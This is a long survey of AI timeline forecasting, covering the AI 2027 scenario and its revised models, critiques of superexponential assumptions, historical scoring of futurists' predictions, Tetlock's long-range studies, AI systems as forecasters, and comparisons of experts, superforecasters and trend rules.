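Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. In it, a fictional company fully automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence within a year. The group also published models to support the date. The simplest extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could replace a company's best programmers and work much faster. With Lifland's median inputs, it gave September 2028 if the time horizon kept growing exponentially, and January 2027 if growth was *superexponential*, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

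In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of these models. The superexponential version made each doubling of the horizon take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 months, infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total (5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + ...), so the horizon becomes infinite in about four years, whatever its starting value.

Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon 1,000 times today's, or about 10 doublings. That takes 33 months. If today's AI were 1,000 times weaker, it would need 20 doublings, but they would take only 44 months. With exponential growth, the weaker starting point would add more than four years instead of 11 months. The result therefore depended mostly on the choice of curve and little on measurements of current AI. titotal also showed that several other curves fitted METR's data and gave very different forecasts. He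 didn't object to rough models, but thought people shouldn't base major life decisions on them.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model, but he still considered superexponential growth plausible. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so its time horizon will become infinite, which steady exponential growth would never reach. This is a good reason to expect growth to become superexponential at some point, but it doesn't show that this has already happened or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

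The group later found other problems with its old model. The model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. A bug also made partly automated research too fast. The group replaced the model in December 2025, and the new median date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from reducing AI's effect on research before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff added another year, including the computing needed for experiments added one more, and revised estimates of other inputs added the last.

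Very little of this shift came from news about AI. Lifland had partly allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the old model by setting his own forecast at 2030 when the model gave a median of December 2028.

### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, called the AI Futures Model, has 33 adjustable inputs and follows AI research through three stages.

1. AI improves until it becomes an automated coder. Research still needs people with *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them.
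2. AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. AI can then do all AI research without people.
3. AI improves itself, possibly until it becomes superintelligent. The group defines this as being further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last stage can take months or stall until more chips arrive. Which happens depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas run out. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if research taste were the only thing improving. But the simulations vary the inputs, and in 38% of them the doublings get faster.

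The December version used only METR's time horizon to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, with a guess at how long the horizon would have to be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives, coding uplift (how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers) and revenue. In December the group had estimated that leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and that this revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031.

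The table gives each forecaster's median date for an automated coder, after their own adjustments to the model's output.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, the AI Futures Project was responding partly to measurements of newer models and partly to impressions. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

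The August medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed about late dates. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Both assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the methods aren't independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and the rest of the model was the same each time.

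### How one judgement moves the date

Lifland and colleagues also describe a version simple enough to work through by hand. It assumes that the extra speed AI gives to engineers, meaning the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers worked twice as fast with AI in August 2026, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. If *u* is the present speed-up, the wait in months is

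5 × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1))

If *u* is 2, this is 21 months, which gives May 2028. But there is no agreed value for *u*. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey, the average estimate was 4.

| Present speed-up | Basis | Wait | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
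| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's range | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's range | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic survey | 13 months | September 2027 |

The rows differ only in their estimate of how useful AI already is, yet the date moves by more than two and a half years. Assumptions about the future can matter even more. Kwa found that changing the assumption about how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the full model's date from 2028 to 2049.

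A model like this mainly helps people locate their disagreements. Someone who trusts METR's study can put in 1.2 and see how much later the date becomes. But people still have to use their judgement to choose between 1.2 and 2, and they may defer to others when choosing inputs. Kokotajlo thought that survey data suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he chose five months partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher he respects, thought growth was slower.

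Forecasters also adjust the model's output. In December, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo felt that the model's date was too late, but mostly went with it.

A simpler model is easier to check. Kwa built one with eight inputs in about 15 hours, using deliberately cautious assumptions, and got a median of 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research. Only two inputs made much difference: how fast software gets harder to improve and how much progress it takes to automate more tasks. He took his values from other models and from asking people informally, so the similarity between his result and the larger model's isn't independent confirmation. He doubted that anyone could test his model on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

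### Multiplying many steps

A forecaster can also list every step that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They chose ten steps, including cheap robots, a huge increase in chip production and no war that derails progress. Their probabilities ranged from 16% to 95%, and the product was 0.4%.

Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching a low number the "multiple-stage fallacy". People estimating a late step often fail to imagine that all the earlier ones have succeeded. They also avoid probabilities as high as 98%, even when the evidence supports them, and they leave out other ways to reach the same result. Small errors compound across the steps, so if ten steps each deserve 90% and a cautious forecaster gives each 80%, the product falls from 35% to 11%.

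His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages, giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplying. But a candidate who had survived five stages would probably be strong enough to have a much better than 50% chance of surviving the sixth.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the success of the earlier steps. A useful check is to list everything that would have to happen for the world to reach 2043 without AGI, and multiply those probabilities too. If that product is also tiny, some of the estimates must be wrong, because the probabilities of the two outcomes have to add up to 100%.

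Simulations avoid this problem because they run thousands of possible histories and count how many reach the milestone by each date. But a related problem can arise when a simulation draws each input independently, as Kwa's model does, because high and low draws then tend to cancel out. Suppose four inputs each have a typical error that moves the date by 5 years. Together they typically move it by 10 years if the errors are independent, but by 20 if they all go in the same direction. Cotra's errors about growth rates mostly went in the same direction, which is one reason her range was too narrow.

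### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* team compared its scenario with events and estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 it revised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months, until about March 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would arrive between mid-2027 and January 2028.

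The authors graded their own predictions, and a single percentage averages over very different ones. Even so, the scenario was specific enough that it could have been clearly wrong, and 65% is a respectable result for a forecast that many readers considered absurdly fast. The result also fits Lifland's own forecasts, in which he allowed for unknown mistakes by expecting things to take longer.

The grades are much weaker evidence about the most disputed part of the scenario, the leap to superintelligence. That leap depends on feedback that only becomes strong once AI does most of the research. Up to the middle of 2026, a forecaster could have done well by extending existing trends and assuming modest help from AI, and someone who expects the feedback to fade could have predicted 2025 equally well.

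## The record of long-range technology forecasts

The *AI 2027* team could grade only the first year or so of its scenario, but forecasts from the 1960s have had time to come true or fail. People have scored some of them, usually by *hit rate*, the share of predictions that came true.

### Panels and professional futurists

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran one of the first large Delphi studies at the RAND Corporation in 1964. They asked 82 experts for forecasts up to 50 years ahead on subjects such as automation, space travel and scientific breakthroughs. The experts expected reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Two careful graders could give these forecasts very different hit rates because some of the terms are vague. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range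 Forecasting?*, notes that "wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and the internet reached those sizes in different decades. The study also did not define "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

Japan's government has run a national Delphi survey roughly every five years since 1971. The first covered more than 600 possible developments in science and technology. About 20 years later, government researchers judged that somewhat under 30% of them had fully happened and that nearly two thirds had happened at least in part.

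In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In an assessment published in 2002, Richard Albright judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, according to Karnofsky's summary in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. About 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications were accurate, compared with less than half in every other field. This fits the tests of cost trends, because computing had long, steady trends that a forecaster could extend.

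Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser took them to be 90–95% confident in their forecasts. A hit rate of 45% would be fine for someone who claimed to be 45% sure. But someone who gives 100 forecasts a 90% chance each and gets 45 right has an average Brier score of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every forecast 50%.

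### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when they aren't famous for being right about it. He asked Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-20th-century science fiction. Arb used only their nonfiction. It collected 475 files, covering about a third of that work, and pulled out every prediction it could find. It then rated each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and gave it a difficulty score based on how far it departed from what people believed at the time.

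The table shows hit rates for predictions at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous ones. The middle column covers predictions purely about what technology would be able to do.

| | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

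In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and look at photographs. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, sums up the writers' predictions as not great but not terrible. That seems right, though the percentages are less reliable than they look. If the ambiguous predictions count as failures, the overall rates fall to 35%, 40% and 28%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Asimov and Clarke also did slightly better on "difficult" predictions than on the rest, which suggests either the samples are too small or the difficulty scores don't measure difficulty very well.

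### A harsher grader

On his personal blog, a software engineer scored a different set of people and reached a much bleaker conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the subjects himself. Among those who had made enough checkable predictions, the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, had mostly been too vague to score.

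For comparison, he added some people he remembered as being good at prediction. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right, though most of them looked only 5 to 10 years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets.

The blogger thought the futurists failed because they applied one big idea to everything, knew little about the details and didn't study their own mistakes. Dixon, for instance, correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper but misjudged what people would do as a result, concluding that homes would have many lines by 2005. This diagnosis resembles what Tetlock found about political experts with a single big idea, but it is less well supported because the blogger chose the successful forecasters from memory.

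### Why the grades differ

Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades his predictions. An article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. A blogger who checked the same list got 7%. Karnofsky describes two other assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Among those about 2009, roughly as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Among those about 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

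Vague wording explains part of the spread, because a grader has to decide how to score a prediction that is half right. Karnofsky's summary groups "weakly true" predictions with "true" ones, while the blogger mostly counted a prediction as wrong unless it was right as written.

The choice of predictions also matters. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right can still point to 20 successes, and few readers will look up the other 480. Arb and the blogger both tried to avoid this bias by searching whole texts, but they searched the work of different people. Wikipedia's futurists built their careers on dramatic visions, so one would expect more of their predictions to fail.

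Even if everyone agreed on the hit rates, they would mean little without a baseline for how likely the events seemed to informed people at the time. Caplan's perfect record came largely from betting against unlikely events, whereas a 10% hit rate would be remarkable for events thought to have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Arb tried to allow for this by scoring predictions for difficulty, but its scorers did so decades later, knowing how things had turned out.

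### Can the old forecasts settle the question?

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of 10 years or more, so Muehlhauser searched the literature on its behalf. He also commissioned a new study from researchers who had already done a large and unusually transparent one. He concluded that past exercises provide very little evidence for or against long-range forecasting.

Besides vague wording, he found that forecasters rarely said how confident they were and had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies had ever gone back to check them. Few studies could show why one method did better than another. He also doubted that he could learn much from forecasts in other settings about the ones his colleagues made when awarding grants.

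A forecast that Muehlhauser counts among the precise ones shows how hard the problem of baselines is. In 1980 someone predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was off by only 4%, though it overstated the growth by about a tenth. But extending the 1975 growth rate of about 1.8% a year gives 6.4 billion, so simple extrapolation would have been almost as accurate.

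Karnofsky accepts that the evidence is poor but finds it somewhat encouraging. He thinks people tend to get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right and are far too confident about them. Two other studies, of which he had read only the abstracts, found 76% and 37%. He thinks current forecasts about transformative AI should do better than the science fiction writers did, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, compared arguments and stated probabilities. In his view, even a hit rate like Asimov's would be enough reason to take the forecasts seriously.

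This record is a reasonable answer to people who say that nobody can predict anything decades ahead. It doesn't support giving AI forecasts a 40–50% probability of being right, since that would treat them as typical of a set made up largely of remarks about rockets and household gadgets. It also can't show that extra effort helps, because nobody has compared careful long-range forecasts with casual ones on the same questions. Karnofsky had already argued publicly that AI could make this the most important century in history, so a dismal record would have been awkward for him, but he published the predictions so that readers could grade them again.

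### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Some of the best long-range evidence comes from questions that Tetlock asked as a sideline to his study of political experts. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely it was that various countries would, within 5, 10 and 25 years, test a nuclear weapon and officially declare that they had one. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) published the results after the last forecasts came due.

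The forecasters gave probabilities for fairly well-defined events, so the researchers could calculate Brier scores and compare them with the scores of two simple rules. One rule predicted no change anywhere. The other gave every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change later occurred. The second rule is hard to beat because nobody could have known that share in advance. The table shows scores for the 25-year forecasts.

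| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| True average rate for every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than non-specialists did. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to the others, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists were no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes, though both groups beat the simple rules. A likely reason for the difference is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, while a border can depend on a war or referendum that nobody has planned yet.

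The nuclear result depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. India had already exploded a device in 1974, so the question was whether it would test again and declare itself a nuclear power. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up discussion, reports that, given one country that later became a declared nuclear power and one that didn't, a specialist's 25-year forecasts would rank the first higher 97% of the time. It suggests that many of the questions were easy and that the forecasters were also unusually good.

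Some of the conditions made accurate forecasting harder. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so they had to write zero for anything they thought very unlikely. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.

Many forecasters also had trouble judging how risk accumulates over time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Tetlock and colleagues found that people whose five-year forecast was 10% or higher usually gave lower forecasts for later dates than this formula implies. Proliferation specialists came closest to it. The formula assumes constant risk, so departing from it isn't always a mistake, but the same habit could easily distort a timeline extrapolated from a guess about the next few years.

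Nuclear weapons had existed for more than 40 years by 1988, so the study tested whether people could predict who would acquire a known technology. It is much weaker evidence of whether people can predict an invention, since they may not know what the technology will be or whether it will work.

### From short questions to long ones

Nearly all forecasters with proven records earned them on questions about the near future. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead, according to Muehlhauser. An important question for anyone who relies on superforecasters is whether these forecasters are also better at predicting events decades away.

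Tetlock's results offer a little support for the idea that skill carries over within a subject. As the forecast period lengthened, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons, and specialists had no advantage on borders even over five years. But this compares only two subjects, and the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came from their knowledge of that subject. It doesn't show that a good generalist keeps an edge over long periods.

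In 1997 Tetlock also asked when someone would next use a nuclear weapon in combat. The average forecasts show how hard it is to settle a long-range dispute with a short record.

| Chance of nuclear use within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better record so far. That record doesn't help in estimating the risk by 2097, because the two groups gave nearly the same answer. A nuclear war in the first 10 years would also have reversed this ranking, giving the specialists the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. A forecaster who gives a low probability to a rare disaster will look good in almost every year before it happens, whether or not the low probability was justified.

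### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now serious competitors to people at forecasting over short periods. In a Metaculus tournament in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did not do significantly better than giving every question a 50% chance. By the spring of 2026, an AI system from the start-up Preseen had come third, behind two humans, in the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a statistical dead heat, because luck plays a large part in such contests. Partway through the summer contest, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, along with two AI systems, and Preseen's entry had dropped to 40th.

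These systems are usually commercial models such as Claude or ChatGPT, run inside software that guides them through a long research process. Metaculus estimated that the software helped about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In early 2026 superforecasters still led its overall ranking, but AI systems caught up later in the year. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already argued that such a result would mean less than it seemed. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, which suit machines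 that can process a lot of numbers. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, and with enough attempts one of them may beat the human score by chance.

Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter, but these are fair criticisms. The comparison also favours the humans in one way, however. As a reader pointed out in the comments on an earlier ForecastBench update from the Forecasting Research Institute, it compares a single AI with the median of a group of superforecasters, so only the humans benefit from combining forecasts. The Metaculus Cup avoids the problem of old human scores, because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. Together, the two results are strong evidence that AI is now about as good as the best humans on ordinary short-run questions.

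When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer models are probably better, but the institute was still working on a way to measure by how much.

Causal questions are harder still. Consider the question of whether AGI will arrive sooner if governments restrict the sale of computer chips. Governments may be most likely to do this when AI is advancing quickly, so the correct conditional answer could be "sooner", even if the restrictions themselves cause a delay. A policymaker wants to know about the delay, but no real-world outcome will reveal it, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. How well skill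 at forecasting the game will carry over to real policies is another open question.

AI systems also seem to share the human tendency to underestimate AI progress. However, progress in different areas of AI tends to go together, so several forecasts that were too low may reflect a single mistake. Telling an AI to reason like someone who expects very fast progress doesn't fix the problem, because the AI raises all its estimates without working out what fast progress would imply for each question.

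To test AI on long-range questions, researchers would ideally train a system only on data from before some past date, ask it about the following decades, and score the answers immediately. But it is hard to make sure that no later information gets into the training data. Until someone manages this, researchers can only compare AI forecasts with human ones. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The 7% forecast took five minutes and cost $8, so AI can produce such forecasts far more cheaply than people can. But all three forecasters may have reasoned from the same evidence in the same way, and nobody can score their forecasts until 2040.

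## Direct comparisons of the methods

Records from different decades and subjects can't show which method is best, since a method may look good only because its questions were easy. A fair test compares several methods' answers to the same questions with what happened. Few such tests exist, and the clearest is about the cost of energy.

### Experts against cost trends

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng and colleagues studied six energy technologies for which they had both old expert forecasts and known costs. The expert forecasts came from *expert elicitation*, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs as well as a central guess. Meng and colleagues then made forecasts using Wright's law and Moore's law, starting from various past years, and compared all the forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

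The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. The researchers also compared forecasts of 2030 costs for 10 technologies, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower than those of the trend-based models. Given the results for 2019, the experts had little reason to give narrower ranges.

The experts and the models both underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change in the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and market forces. Averaging the two sets of forecasts would not have removed this error, because both were wrong in the same direction.

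The comparison is slightly biased towards the models because the researchers ran them years later, when they already knew that Wright's law and Moore's law had held up fairly well, while the experts had to make their forecasts at the time. Six technologies is also a small sample, and all of them had enough history to fit a trend.

Experts may help predict costs better if researchers ask them about the technology instead of its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rated how complex a technology's design was and how much each unit had to be customised. The researchers converted these ratings into a rate at which costs should fall as output grows. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. However, these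 costs were already known, which may have influenced the ratings.

Models don't remove the need for judgement either, because someone has to decide which version of a model is closer to the truth. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, and finds that reasonable versions of a cost model can give very different forecasts even if they assume the same learning rate. Suppose costs fall 20% each time the total number made doubles, and manufacturers have made 900 electrolysers of one type and 100 of another. If they make 300 more of the second type, its total doubles twice and its cost should fall by 36%. But if each type benefits fully from experience with the other, the fall depends on the combined total, which grows by only 30%, so the cost should fall by about 8%.

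### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated and forecast again. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that they also had an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.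 For questions about more distant dates, the organisers used reciprocal scoring.

Despite these incentives, neither side persuaded the other. In the institute's 2023 report on the tournament, the median expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The adversarial collaboration held the following year sought to explain why such gaps persist.

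By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results, including the probability each group had given to what AI achieved on four well-known tests.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
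| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

### Level overall, far apart on AI

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

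The two groups could score about the same overall because the AI questions were only a small part of the test. If every question had a yes-or-no answer, the experts' average Brier score on the four AI outcomes would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. The superforecasters could make up the difference by scoring 0.03 better on each of the other 34 questions.

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about two climate technologies, but superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

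The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did in both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. It isn't clear that either group was better at telling which technologies would advance quickly. Ten more questions about AI might have given the experts a clear win in the tournament, and ten more about green technology might have given the superforecasters one.

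The climate results are also evidence against the idea that forecasters always underestimate new technology, which a reader might take from Meng and colleagues' study. The technologies in that study already had a record of costs, and *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many forecasts for solar panels and batteries, which are improving quickly, are still too pessimistic. Carbon capture from the air, by contrast, had barely started by 2022. Under Wright's law, costs fall only as people build, so anyone who expected many new plants that were never built would also have expected cost reductions that didn't happen.

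### People against simple rules

Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is roughly the difference between a typical participant and one who beats five out of six others. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

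The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules would do less well on a question about a sudden breakthrough. Still, trends did at least as well as people both here and in Meng and colleagues' study. On a question with a good historical series and a deadline a few years away, a forecaster who departs from the trend should have a specific reason.

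### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped to use the resolved questions to learn whose views about distant risks to trust more. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' forecasts of catastrophes by 2100. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with any of these forecasts, so neither the people worried about extinction nor the sceptics were clearly more accurate.

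This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because luck has a large effect on scores from 38 questions. If the true correlation between forecasting skill and views on risk were 0.3, but skill explained only a tenth of the variation in scores, the measured correlation would be about 0.09. With 169 people, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.08 in either direction, so the organisers would have had trouble detecting such a relationship.

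More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 comparison covers more recent forecasts, most of which were too low. Superforecasters missed by more than AI experts did. Todd has a stake in the result because he had argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He was also partly evaluating his own forecasts, since he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025. He chose which questions to discuss, but he reports several of his own forecasts that turned out badly.

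The Forecasting Research Institute has published results for some of the same questions, so readers can check part of Todd's account. The first two rows of the table use the institute's figures, and the last two use his.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard coding problems, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
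| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The two accounts give different AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, and neither explains the difference. Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* puts OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 33% and says the question will resolve at that level or higher. A reader commented on the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them. A score of 53% would be eight out of 15, so Todd may be quoting a different system on the same test.

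Todd's conclusion holds with either figure, because the experts had expected only 14% and he had expected 23%. The median expert did not expect 33% until the end of 2030. But each problem accounts for almost seven percentage points, so the exact size of the forecasting errors means little.

Todd's claim about METR's time horizon needs a larger correction. He says that most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. In the survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May, only the public's median was as low as three hours. The 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published on 8 May was still below the other two medians. Those medians were probably too low, since METR's figure had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but the May result alone didn't prove that.

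### Forecasters who got the benchmarks right

Not everyone underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, mostly recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The respondents already expected very fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

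| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
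| Americans who name computers or technological advance as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents were also reasonably well calibrated on the benchmarks. Of those who gave 80% intervals, between 70% and 87% had the result inside their interval, depending on the benchmark. For revenue, only 58% did.

Luck partly explains why the FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Forecasts made afterwards were somewhat too high. The two errors partly cancelled out, giving a combined median of 40%.

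Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. They did slightly worse, though the difference could be chance. As in the tournament, short-run accuracy didn't show whose long-run forecast was right. One reason may be that people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil considers benchmarks a poor guide to how close AI is to doing everything people can.

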